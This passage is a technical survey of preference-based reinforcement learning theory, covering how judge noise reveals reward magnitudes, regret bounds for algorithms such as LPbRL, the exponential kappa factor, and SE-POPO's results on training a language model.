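Shah and colleagues also compared the two in theory, using normally distributed errors for both. With scores, the smallest achievable squared error per item is the noise variance times the number of items, divided by the number of measurements, regardless of how large the true scores are. With comparisons, the error shrinks at the same rate in the number of measurements, but the bounds depend on the range of the scores relative to the noise. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that the choice between the methods depends only on the two noise levels and this range, not on the number of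 items or measurements. However, the constants in the bounds are too loose to settle many real cases. If the range limit equals the noise level, the upper bound that Shah and colleagues prove for comparisons is more than 500 million times their lower bound. They recommend running a small pilot on items with known true values to see how noisy each method is.

### Noise carries the size of the gap

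Noise makes learning harder, but the duel model needs some of it. Suppose the person judging the tea robot never makes a mistake. A dry run across the rug always beats the long route, and the long route always beats a spill. A dry run is worth 3 to this person. If it were worth 4, the person would give the same answers, but the short route would average ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 1 = 2.75 and beat the long route's 2.5. The robot therefore couldn't learn which policy to choose from any number of duels between these runs.

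How often a noisy judge makes mistakes shows how close two runs are in reward. If a dry run is worth 3, it beats the long route in 62% of duels, and if it is worth 4, it wins 82%. Over 50 duels, we expect about 31 wins in the first case and 41 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 3 in each.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make this precise by asking which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of a given kind. Their Boltzmann comparisons are duels with the logistic link and a known β. If the judge compares every pair of possible pieces of trajectory, including an empty piece whose value of zero fixes the level, the duels determine the reward of every possible step exactly. If the judge compares only whole trajectories, the duels determine the gaps between scores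 but not fully how the reward is spread over the steps.

Comparisons without noise reveal less about the rewards than noisy ones do. They never reveal the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they reveal only the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are positive, negative or zero. Noisy comparisons reveal everything noiseless ones do, because anyone who knows the win probabilities can tell which trajectory is better by checking which probabilities exceed one half. In the paper's terms, noisy comparisons give *cardinal* information (how much better), while noiseless ones give *ordinal* information (which is better). Ordinal information is enough to find the best policy only when the environment involves no chance.

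Noiseless comparisons can reveal more than the order of the trajectories. Skalse and colleagues also show that in some environments, where there are enough different trajectories to compare, noiseless comparisons determine the whole reward except for its scale. Suppose the robot can make the person wait before it delivers the tea, and every second of waiting lowers the reward by the same amount. The robot can then look for the wait that makes a dry run exactly as good as the long route, and the wait that makes the long route as bad as a spill. With a perfect judge, each answer can halve the range, so ten answers narrow 60 seconds down to 0.06. The short route is the better policy if the first wait is more than a third of the second, so about twenty duels are enough to choose between the routes. With the noisy judge and no waiting, 100 duels of each kind leave the estimate only about 2.3 standard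 errors from the break-even point. Noise is valuable when the available trajectories are too few or too coarsely spaced for this kind of search.

Asking a perfect judge about gambles is another way to get magnitudes. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless preferences between probability distributions over trajectories, ranked by average score, determine the scores up to level and scale. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic construction of a utility function. The person, instead of the robot, would have to weigh the risk by answering questions such as "do you prefer the long route for certain, or a dry run with a one-in-four risk of a spill?"

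### Is it safe to rely on the noise?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, accept that noise can reveal magnitudes but think it's unwise to depend on it. In their example, the right choice between a safe action and a risky one changes when the prize for winning goes from 9 to 11. Noiseless comparisons are identical in both cases, so the learner can tell them apart only when there is noise, and only by assuming that human error has one very specific shape. They call this "an undesirable crutch". Skalse and colleagues concede that their own theorem also relies heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on infinite data, and that cardinal information would be lost under many other kinds of noise.

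To see how much the shape matters, we can let the learner assume the logistic link when the judge follows Thurstone's model with errors of the same standard deviation. With unlimited duels, the learner estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.89 and a true gap of 2 as 1.86. Both estimates are low by nearly the same factor, and a common factor doesn't change the ranking of policies. But the learner overestimates larger gaps by increasing factors, estimating a gap of 5 as 5.8 and a gap of 10 as 17.9.

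This can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose a gamble scores 8 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, while the safe alternative always scores 0 (these figures are also invented). The gamble's true average is −0.1, but the learner estimates 8 as 12.2 and −1 as −0.89, computes an average of about +0.4, and picks the gamble. More data won't help, because the error is in the curve. Skalse and colleagues are right when the gaps are small, because every smooth symmetric curve is nearly straight near zero. Knox and colleagues' objection is right for large gaps, where the estimate depends on the frequency of very rare mistakes and nobody knows how those behave.

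Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which the judge compares decisions instead of outcomes and marks down a stretch of behaviour for every action that falls short of the best one available. (They call this shortfall "regret", but it applies to one stretch of behaviour and is not the running total used to measure a learning agent.) Such a judge prefers the long route even to a dry run across the rug, because crossing the rug was the worse decision. They prove that unlimited labels of this kind identify a reward with the right set of best policies even if the judge never errs, so noise is unnecessary.

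This replaces an assumption about the judge's errors with one about the judge's expertise, since the judge has to know how often the rug causes a spill. Knox and colleagues tested how well the two models predict 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned a delivery game. Their model did better, with an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for a coin flip, but neither model came close to explaining the answers fully. The game involved no chance, so the data don't show whether people would disregard luck when a run happens to avoid a spill.

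Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who demonstrate a task instead of judging duels, and measured how well an ideal observer could infer their reward. In small random environments with 64 possible rewards, people who chose actions with Boltzmann noise at β = 10 revealed more about their reward than perfectly rational people did, provided that the observer knew the noise model. As with duels, this is because a perfectly rational person acts the same way under many different rewards, while a noisy person makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. But when the simulated people had systematic biases and the observer treated these as plain noise, the observer could infer the reward less accurately than if it had ignored their behaviour.

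*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a less favourable result for actual comparisons of trajectories. In its simulations, drawing labels with β = 1 or flipping 10% of the answers made the learned reward worse. The reward still predicted held-out preferences well, but policies trained on it performed poorly because they moved into situations that the comparisons had not covered. The identifiability theorems don't rule this out, because they assume unlimited comparisons of every pair. When labels are limited, the harm from the extra randomness can outweigh the benefit of learning the magnitudes.

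### The most informative amount of noise

If no noise hides the size of the gap and pure noise hides everything, there should be a best amount in between. The following calculation finds it; the result is not from any of the papers above. Let the judge's inverse temperature β be known, so that p = σ(βΔ). By the same steps as before, the information about a fixed gap Δ is

I(Δ) = β² · p(1 − p)

The factor β² grows as the judge becomes more consistent, because the curve gets steeper. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks, because upsets get rarer. Write x for βΔ. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

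x · tanh(x/2) = 2

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The solution is x ≈ 2.4, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.92. The most informative judge for measuring a gap picks the better trajectory about 92% of the time and is wrong about once in twelve duels.

| βΔ | Share of correct labels | Duels to measure the gap with a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 56% | 7,000 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 390 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
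| 4.8 | 99.2% | 540 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Learning from a judge who is twice or half as consistent as the ideal one takes at most about two and a half times as many duels, while learning from a judge who is one-tenth as consistent takes thirty times as many.

No judge is ideal for every pair. In the tea example, the gap of 0.5 between a dry run and the long route calls for β = 4.8, and the gap of 3.5 between the long route and a spill calls for β = 0.7. In both cases, β times the gap is about 2.4. The agent usually can't choose β, but it can often choose which trajectories to compare, and the best gaps are again those where this product is about 2.4. To measure a gap of 10 when β = 1, it can find trajectories in between and add up the smaller gaps. With three evenly spaced intermediate trajectories, each gap is 2.5 and the whole measurement takes about 23,000 duels instead of 2.2 million.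 Closer comparisons help only up to a point. With nine intermediate trajectories, the measurement would take about 51,000 duels, because the errors of ten small steps add up.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies this trade-off to choosing comparisons for training language models. When scores are linear in features, a duel's information about the weights grows with the square of the difference in features and is multiplied by p(1 − p). The best comparisons therefore have a large difference in features and an uncertain outcome. The method picks a batch of comparisons that makes the determinant of the combined information matrix large, which favors batches that cover many directions in feature space.

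This calculation depends on knowing β. If the agent has to learn β too, it can recover only the ratios between gaps, though these are enough to rank policies. If the agent only needs to know which of two trajectories is better, a more consistent judge always reduces the number of duels needed, so no intermediate amount of noise is best.

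## How does a learner get from noisy duels to a regret bound?

So far we have counted the duels it takes to measure the gap between two given trajectories. An agent that learns as it acts has a harder problem, because it uses earlier labels to pick each duel and incurs regret for every duel it picks. To bound that regret, we have to show that its error in estimating the judge's weights shrinks quickly, and that it stops running bad policies as the error shrinks. We will follow LPbRL (Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning), the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, closely because we can trace each part of its bound to one source of error.

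Suppose first that the agent knows the transition dynamics, so only the judge's weights w* are unknown. It can then compute the average features φ(π) of any policy without running it. The tea robot's features are a constant 1, whether it takes the long route, and whether it spills, so the short route averages (1, 0, 0.25) and the long route (1, 1, 0).

### One round of LPbRL

In each round, the agent does the following:

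1. It fits weights to all the labels it has received.
2. It works out how far these weights could be from w*.
3. It keeps every policy that no other policy beats by more than this uncertainty.
4. It runs the two kept policies whose score gap is the most uncertain.
5. It receives a label and adds it to the data.

Write x for the difference in features between the two trajectories in a duel, and o for the label. The fit is by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable, with a penalty on long weight vectors. The agent maximizes

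Σ [ o · log σ(⟨x, w⟩) + (1 − o) · log(1 − σ(⟨x, w⟩)) ] − (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

over w, where the sum runs over past duels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

Σ ( o − σ(⟨x, ŵ⟩) ) · x = λŵ

Without the penalty, the fitted weights predict the same number of wins as the agent observed. Suppose a dry run wins 62 of 100 duels against the long route, and a spill wins 3 of 100. The unpenalized fit puts a dry run ln(62/38) = 0.49 above the long route and a spill ln(97/3) = 3.48 below it. The weights for the long route and for a spill are then −0.49 and −3.97, close to the true −0.5 and −4. The short route's estimated score minus the long route's is 0.49 − ¼ × 3.97 = −0.50.

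To decide whether a gap of that size is reliable, the agent keeps a d × d matrix that records which feature differences it has already compared:

V̄ = κλI + Σ zzᵀ, with z = φ(π) − φ(π′) for each past pair of policies

The uncertainty about a new feature difference z is then proportional to ‖z‖ = √(zᵀV̄⁻¹z). If the agent has compared the same two policies n times, ‖z‖ for their feature difference is about 1/√n, like an ordinary standard error. It stays large for differences unlike any the agent has tried.

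The agent drops a policy if another policy's estimated lead over it exceeds γ times this uncertainty. γ has to be large enough that the agent almost never drops the best policy, and most of the proof consists of working out how large that is.

### The noise in the labels

The error in a label, η = o − σ(⟨x, w*⟩), lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero whatever happened earlier. A sequence of such errors is called a *martingale difference sequence*. The proof relies on this weaker property instead of independence because the agent uses past labels to choose its duels.

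The noise affects the fit only through the sum S = Σ η·x. In one dimension, with x = 1 in every duel, S is a sum of n fair errors and so has a typical size of √n. The recorded information is also n, so S divided by the square root of the information stays at a roughly constant size. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved the version for d dimensions in 2011. With probability at least 1 − δ, the normalized sum stays below roughly

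√( log(1/δ) + d log t )

in every round t at once. The factor d is there because the noise can push the estimate in d directions, and the logarithms are the price of a bound that holds in every round.

This result requires only that the errors are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with some standard deviation R. Novoseller and colleagues use the same condition, note that any bounded error satisfies it, and take R to be at most 1. R = ½ would be enough, because the two possible errors of a label are always exactly 1 apart. Neither value depends on the score gap, so the proof treats labels from lopsided and even duels as equally noisy.

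### Where κ comes in

The bound on S limits the error in predicted wins, but the agent needs to know the error in the weights. In one dimension, with no penalty and x = 1 in all n duels, the fit gives

n · ( σ(ŵ) − σ(w*) ) = S

The difference between the two probabilities is the difference between the weights times the slope of the link somewhere in between. To get the error in the weight, we divide by that slope. The slope is at least 1/κ, so

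|ŵ − w*| ≤ κ · |S| / n

κ enters the bound through the division by a slope. A reward meter's readings are already in units of score, so the same argument for a meter involves no such division and no κ.

In d dimensions the argument is the same, with V = κλI + Σ xxᵀ in place of n. The slope is at least 1/κ only if both sets of weights respect the length limit W, and the fitted weights may not. LPbRL therefore replaces them with weights w^L of length at most W whose predicted wins are as close as possible to those of ŵ. Because w* is itself one of the candidates, this replacement at most doubles the error. The result, which Pacchiano and colleagues take from work on logistic bandits by Faury and colleagues, is

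‖w^L − w*‖ ≤ 2κβₜ, where βₜ = √λ · W + √( log(1/δ) + 2d · log(1 + tB/(κλd)) )

with the length on the left measured using V. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around w^L, narrow in the directions that the agent has often compared. It is the agent's *confidence set*. With high probability, it contains the true weights in every round.

Pacchiano and colleagues define κ over vectors x of length at most B, but the difference between two feature vectors can be 2B long. With W = B = 1, the correct κ is therefore 9.5, not 5.1.

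The factor κ is also larger than it needs to be, because it combines the flattest part of the link with the noisiest possible label, and these never occur together. For the logistic link, the slope and the variance of the label are both p(1 − p). Dividing a typical error of √(p(1 − p)) by this slope gives 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is at most √κ. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a confidence set whose radius grows with √κ. Instead of bounding S and dividing by the slope, they use a result that bounds how much better the fitted weights can explain the labels than w* does. For a κ of 100, their radius grows by a factor of 10, while LPbRL's grows by a factor of 100.

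### From single runs to policy averages

The judge compares single runs, while regret depends on the average scores of policies. Each run by the short route either spills the tea or doesn't, but the route's average features include 0.25 spills. The confidence set uses V, built from the runs, and the rule for dropping policies uses V̄, built from the averages, so the proof has to show that V̄ doesn't overstate what the agent has learned.

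On average it understates it. In a duel between the short and long routes, the squared spill feature averages 0.25, while the square of its average is 0.0625. The runs therefore provide four times as much information about the weight on spills as V̄ counts. By bad luck the robot might see unusually few spills, and Pacchiano and colleagues bound this risk with a second martingale argument. They first fix one direction in feature space, and then cover all directions with a fine grid. With high probability,

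V̄ ≤ 2V + 84B²d · log((1 + 2T)/δ) · I

(For matrices, ≤ means that the inequality holds in every direction.) Measured with V̄, the error in the weights is then at most

4κβₜ + α, where α = 20BW · √( d · log(T(1 + 2T)/δ) )

The term α contains no κ because it comes from the randomness of the environment. The agent can see how each run turned out, so it doesn't have to invert a curve.

### Adding up the regret

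Suppose the confidence set holds and the agent runs policy π. The best policy π* has a true lead over π that exceeds its estimated lead by at most γ times the uncertainty about their difference. The estimated lead is also at most γ times that uncertainty, because otherwise the agent would have dropped π. So π falls short of π* by at most 2γ times that uncertainty.

The agent doesn't know which policy is π*, but π* is among the policies it has kept. It ran the most uncertain pair from that group, with uncertainty u, so the uncertainty about the pair π* and π is at most u. The same holds for the other policy in the duel, so the regret of a round is at most 2γu.

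This choice of pair avoids a difficulty that Novoseller and colleagues describe. The usual proofs for linear bandits assume that the agent learns about every option that adds to its regret. In a duel, both trajectories add to the regret, but the agent learns only about their difference. LPbRL chooses the pair so that this difference is always at least as uncertain as the difference that causes its regret.

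It remains to add up the uncertainties over T rounds. With a single feature and x = 1, the uncertainty after n duels is 1/√n, so the squared uncertainties add up to about ln T. The *elliptical potential lemma* extends this to d features. Each duel with uncertainty u multiplies the determinant of V̄ by 1 + u². (The determinant measures how much the agent has learned in all directions taken together.) Features have bounded length, so after T duels the determinant can have grown by at most a factor of about (1 + T/d)ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives

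Σ log(1 + u²) ≤ d · log(1 + T/d)

and since u² ≤ 2 log(1 + u²) when u is at most 1, the squared uncertainties add up to at most 2d · log(1 + T/d). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the u's is at most the square root of T times the sum of their squares, which is about √(2dT log T). An agent can be very uncertain about a few duels or slightly uncertain about many, but it can't stay very uncertain for long.

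Multiplying this by the radius gives Pacchiano and colleagues' Theorem 1. With high probability,

R(T) ≤ (4κβ_T + 2α) · √( 2dT · log(1 + TB/(κd)) )

The radius β_T grows like √(d log T), and the sum of uncertainties contributes a factor of √(dT log T). The leading term is therefore κd√T, up to logarithms. It doesn't depend on the number of states or actions because the agent already knows the dynamics.

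### How good is the bound?

Pacchiano and colleagues summarize Theorem 1 in a remark that gives the regret as (W√(κB) + WB) · d√T, up to logarithms, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The term W√(κB) comes from the penalty part of βₜ, since κ√λ·W equals W√(κB) when λ = B/κ. The label-noise part has no factor of √λ to offset κ, so it contributes κd√T. The remark omits that term, although it is the larger one when κ is large. The rates in the paper's abstract don't include κ. For known dynamics the abstract gives SHd√T, where S seems to be an older name for W and not the number of states, on which Theorem 1 doesn't depend.

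Two constants also need correcting. The algorithm as printed drops policies using γ = 2κβₜ + α, but the proof requires γ = 4κβₜ + α to guarantee that the best policy is kept. The elliptical potential step needs κλ to be at least 4B², but the paper assumes only that it is at least B. Correcting both changes the constants in the bound but not its κd√T rate.

No algorithm can improve on the d√T part by more than logarithmic factors. In linear bandits, every algorithm has regret Ω(d√T), or at least a constant times d√T, on some problem. Pacchiano and colleagues extend this lower bound to preferences using a known reduction between the two kinds of regret. The bound doesn't contain κ, so it doesn't settle whether a flatter link must increase regret.

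The constants matter in practice because the agent uses them to decide which routes to drop. For the tea robot, d = 3, W = 5.02 and B = 1.41. If we generously assume the robot knows that no score gap exceeds 4, κ is 57. With T = 100 million and δ = 0.05, the printed formula for γ gives about 2,800. The long route leads by 0.5, so the robot drops the short route once γ/√n falls below 0.5, which takes about 31 million duels. With ordinary standard errors, the two routes would be two standard errors apart after about 200 duels. We calculated both duel counts ourselves. The proof establishes how regret grows, but running LPbRL in practice would require a much smaller γ, which would mean giving up the guarantee.

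### When the agent must also learn the dynamics

If the robot doesn't know how often the rug causes a spill, it can't compute φ(π). In that case, LPbRL estimates the transition probabilities from observed transitions and computes each policy's average features in the estimated model. It allows for errors in the model by adding a bonus for every state-action pair that a policy is likely to visit. After N visits to a pair, that pair's bonus is proportional to 1/√N, up to a cap.

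The agent drops a policy only if its disadvantage against another policy exceeds the uncertainty about the weights plus these bonuses for both policies. It picks the next pair to run by maximizing the sum of both kinds of uncertainty, so it may run a policy to learn what the judge values or to learn where an action leads.

The bonuses add up slowly. Over N visits to one pair, 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, and across all pairs the total is at most of order √(|S||A|TH), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − 15δ,

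R(T) ≤ Õ( κd√T + H^(3/2) · √(|S||A|dTH) + H|S| · √(|A|dTH) )

The factor κ multiplies only the first term. Errors about the dynamics don't pass through the link function, because the agent observes the transitions directly. In an environment with many states and a fairly noisy judge, the dynamics terms can easily be larger.

The abstract gives this rate as (√d + H² + |S|)√(dT) + √(|S||A|TH), which omits κ and some other factors in the theorem. For example, the theorem's second term is H²√(|S||A|dT), but the abstract has H²√(dT).

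### Why LPbRL is hard to run

LPbRL has to find the pair of policies with the most uncertain difference, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently. When scores add up over steps, the agent can easily find the policy with the highest average score by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. The uncertainty of a pair doesn't add up over steps, because it is the square root of a quadratic expression in how often the policies visit each state. Whether one more visit to a state is useful therefore depends on all the other visits. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that maximizing this kind of uncertainty bonus is computationally intractable even with finitely many states and actions.

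Trying every policy is impractical. Even Novoseller's small test problem has 4,096 policies, or about 10³⁶ if they may depend on the history. LPbRL needs the larger set because it allows history-dependent scores.

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses the same basic design. Its algorithm estimates the dynamics and the preference probabilities by least squares, keeps a set of nearly optimal policies and runs the most exploratory pair of them. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the algorithm's regret is d√(HT) up to logarithmic factors, with no κ because the preference model is linear, but the algorithm is intractable.

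A linear link has a constant slope, so dividing by it multiplies errors by the same factor for every duel. The slope must be small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. For the tea robot it can be at most 1/8, so the factor is at least 8, compared with 57 for the logistic link. Dueling Posterior Sampling, the algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues, also relies on a linear link, but the factor doesn't appear in their analysis because they measure rewards in units that make the slope 1.

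### Exploring at random

Dueling Posterior Sampling avoids the search over pairs of policies. It keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics and rewards, draws two samples from it, and computes the best policy for each sample by working backwards from the last step. It then runs both policies and updates the distribution. Poorly known rewards vary a lot between samples, so the agent keeps trying different policies until the labels narrow the distribution. The method's guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, and Xu and colleagues object that the sampling is too slow for problems with more than a few states.

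Newer algorithms combine random exploration with guarantees for a finite number of rounds. Wu and Sun (2023) did this for linear dynamics in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give that algorithm's regret as d³√(κT), up to logarithms, and improve it to √(κd³T) with their own. Their agent fits weights by maximum likelihood, as LPbRL does, then samples new weights from a normal distribution centered on the fit, with covariance proportional to V⁻¹. Any standard reinforcement learning program can find a good policy for the sampled weights. The agent runs this policy, and the judge compares the run with one from the previous round's policy.

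The proof now needs only a constant probability in each round that the best achievable score under the sampled weights is at least the true best score, so the agent no longer has to consider every plausible policy. When that happens and the resulting policy scores lower than predicted, the labels correct the weights that were too high. Compared with LPbRL, the regret bound gains a factor of √d, while the factor for the link falls from κ to √κ.

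To reduce the burden on the judge, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also give a second version in which the agent collects runs until the determinant of its information matrix has grown by a fixed factor, then sends the judge a batch of comparisons. The determinant can't grow by that factor very often, so with d = 3, a factor of 2, and features and penalty scaled to 1, a million rounds need at most about 55 batches. Several people can label a batch at the same time. The agent also picks the most informative pairs in each batch, which can reduce the number of labels, although in the worst case any algorithm with regret of order √T needs a number of labels proportional to T.

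Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, drop the assumption of a finite list of features. They assume only that rewards and transition probabilities are smooth functions of the state and action, in a sense given by a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two state-action pairs are. Their algorithm, PROSTO, adds a random smooth function to the estimated reward and runs in time polynomial in the number of episodes. Its regret is proportional to κ, and it grows more slowly than the number of episodes K at a rate that depends on the smoothness. If b > 1 measures how smooth the functions are, the dominant part of the bound grows like K to the power

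1 − (b − 1)² / (2b(b + 1))

For very smooth functions, the regret bound approaches √K. At b = 2 it grows as K^(11/12), so halving the bound on average regret per episode takes 4,096 times as many episodes. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether this rate can be improved.

### Finding a good policy without bounding regret

Xu and colleagues learn a policy without estimating rewards. If the agent has a simulator that can start in any state, it works backwards from the last step. In each state it runs a dueling bandit among the available actions, following each action with the best later policy it has found so far. The judge therefore has to compare partial runs that start in the same state. The method needs about H²|S||A|/ε² duels, up to logarithms, to find a policy within ε of the best, and the lower bound is of order |S||A|/ε². Without a simulator, the agent gives itself an artificial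 reward for reaching a chosen state, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns to take it there.

This method counts wins, so it relies on Xu and colleagues' assumption about winning margins, described earlier. Its constant, C₀, is the smallest ratio of a better policy's winning margin to its lead in average score, and plays a role similar to 1/κ. Each bandit must estimate win rates to within C₀ε/H, so the number of duels grows with 1/C₀². The printed rate omits this factor.

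Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) reduce the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning, so that it can largely be solved with existing algorithms. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues state that this method needs κ²d³/ε² duels, compared with κd³/ε² for a version of their own algorithm that only explores. This version draws its random weights around zero instead of around the current estimate, so it can perform badly throughout training and still return a good policy at the end. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops an algorithm for agents that receive one numerical reward per trajectory, then extends it to duels with the same sample complexity guarantee. Because duels reveal only differences in reward, the extension includes a term that prevents the agent from overestimating the best achievable reward.

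The table leaves out logarithmic factors. "Efficient" means the agent doesn't have to search through all policies, though several methods assume that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem can be solved.

| Method | Preference model | Guarantee | Dependence on κ | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPbRL, Pacchiano and colleagues | Logistic link, known trajectory features | Regret κd√T, plus terms for unknown dynamics | κ | No |
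| Dueling Posterior Sampling, Novoseller and colleagues | Linear link | Sublinear regret in the limit, averaged over a prior | None | For few states |
| Xu and colleagues | Better policies win by a margin of at least C₀ times the score difference | H²\|S\|\|A\|/ε² duels with a simulator | None, but 1/C₀² | Yes |
| *Human-in-the-loop* | Linear | Regret d√(HT) | None | No |
| Wu and Sun | Link function, linear dynamics | Regret d³√(κT) | √κ | Yes |
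| Wang, Liu and Jin | Link function | κ²d³/ε² duels | κ² in duels | Yes |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Logistic link | Regret √(κd³T), or κd³/ε² duels | √κ in regret, κ in duels | Yes |
| PROSTO, Pavlovic and colleagues | Logistic link, smooth rewards and dynamics | Sublinear regret, near √K for very smooth functions | κ | Yes |

A factor of κ² in a count of duels corresponds to a factor of κ in a regret bound, because if n duels leave an error of κ/√n, then reaching an error of ε takes κ²/ε² duels. On the regret scale, the bounds for LPbRL, PROSTO and the method of Wang, Liu and Jin have a factor of κ, while those for the algorithms of Wu and Sun and of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues have a factor of √κ.

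## Must regret grow exponentially with the size of the score gap?

The bounds in the last section contain κ or its square root, and κ can be enormous. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, give the exact formula for the logistic link:

1/σ′(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)

κ is the largest value of this over the possible gaps. If all scores lie between −S and S, the largest gap is 2S, so κ is about e^(2S). Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out that it already exceeds 22,000 at S = 5.

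The table shows how this affects the guarantees for d = 3 features. An agent can't lose more than 2S per round, so a regret bound is informative only when it is below 2S·T. We calculated the last two columns ourselves, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| S | κ | Duels before κd√T is useful | Duels before √(κd³T) is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 200 | 64 |
| 2 | 57 | 1,800 | 96 |
| 3 | 405 | 41,000 | 300 |
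| 5 | 22,000 | 44 million | 5,900 |
| 10 | 490 million | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 33 million |

Large score gaps do occur. Chen and colleagues give the example of questions with a single correct answer, where almost every judge prefers the right response to a wrong one.

Measuring a large score gap does take many duels, about 2.2 million for a gap of 10. But an agent can keep its regret low without measuring the gap. It only has to find out which trajectory is worse and stop producing trajectories like it, and a single duel is usually enough to identify the worse one. So the exponential factor may come from how the algorithms choose their duels, or from how the proofs count errors, rather than from the problem itself.

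### A weak opponent wastes labels

The question became pressing in work on language models, where the policy is a model that receives a prompt and generates a response, which takes the place of the trajectory. Xie and colleagues proposed the XPO algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024). In each round, the current policy generates one response, a fixed reference policy generates the other, and a judge picks the better one. The reference is typically the model as it was before this training began. To encourage exploration, XPO also pushes the policy away from responses the reference generates.

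XPO's bound on the final policy's shortfall contains the factor e^(2R_max), where R_max is the range of the scores. The number of duels depends on the square of that factor, e^(4R_max), which is about 485 million when R_max is 5. Xie and colleagues considered exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it too. Chen and colleagues read this as a conjecture that the factor might be unavoidable, and set out to refute it.

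They attribute the exponential growth to the fixed reference. A response that scores 5 points above a weak opponent wins almost as often as one that scores 6 points above it, so the labels barely show that a policy is a point short of the best. If the opponent were instead as good as the policy's own response, the best response would win 73% of the time and the policy's would win 50%.

The obvious fix is to let the current policy write both responses. Xie and colleagues avoided this because they could show that the policy then sometimes explores too little. SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, is a compromise that keeps the opponent fixed for a while and then replaces it with a better one.

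### How SE-POPO climbs

SE-POPO divides training into intervals. Within an interval, an inner algorithm called POPO plays against a fixed opponent and tries to win as often as possible. Its exploration bonus is the policy's estimated chance of beating the opponent, whereas earlier algorithms used the estimated score. POPO therefore controls preference regret against that opponent:

Σₜ E[ P(y* ≻ y′) − P(yₜ ≻ y′) ]

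where y* is the best response to the prompt, yₜ is the policy's response and y′ is the opponent's. Chen and colleagues bound this by about √(dT), plus a term for the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. No slope appears in the bound, because POPO never has to turn a probability back into a score.

Someone who cares about scores still has to make that conversion, but only when it is cheap. The lemma behind the method says that if the policy's response leads the opponent's by at most 1 point, then

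s(y*) − s(y) ≤ 20·R_max · [ P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′) ]

The condition keeps y on the steep part of the curve or below it. Even if the best response is far out on the flat part, the curve rises substantially between the two, so a large score shortfall always produces a noticeable drop in win rate. By our calculation, the constant could be reduced to 5.1·R_max.

At the start of training the opponent is too weak to meet the condition, but it is also easy to beat, and beating it convincingly is enough to make progress. If the best response wins nearly always and the policy's win rate is within 20 percentage points of that, the policy wins about 80% of its duels. For a single pair of responses, this means a lead of about 1.4 points. The number of duels needed to reach that win rate doesn't depend on how far ahead the best response is. The improved policy then becomes the next opponent, and after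 about R_max intervals the opponent is good enough for the lemma to apply.

In the preprint, Theorem 4.5 states that SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best using

Õ( d · R_max⁷ · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε² )

duels, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. The version published at NeurIPS, *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, also claims polynomial growth. The theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. That is an awkward companion to the Bradley–Terry model, since describing a logistic curve linearly may take many features, though Chen and colleagues say that their results extend beyond the linear case.

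The R_max⁷ factor in SE-POPO's bound is also large. It is always below XPO's e^(4R_max), but it is below κ, which is about e^(R_max), only when the range exceeds roughly 21. At a range of 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million and κ is about 22,000. The exploration method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues needs a number of duels proportional to κ, which suggests it would do better than SE-POPO at that range, although the two bounds use different features and both leave out constants. SE-POPO shows that exponential growth is avoidable in principle, but its theorem offers no practical improvement at moderate ranges.

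### SE-POPO on a language model

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a separate reward model as the judge. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, a standard method that trains the policy directly on the labels and has no exploration bonus.

| Method, after three rounds | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score, adjusted for length | Average length |
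|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 2,358 |

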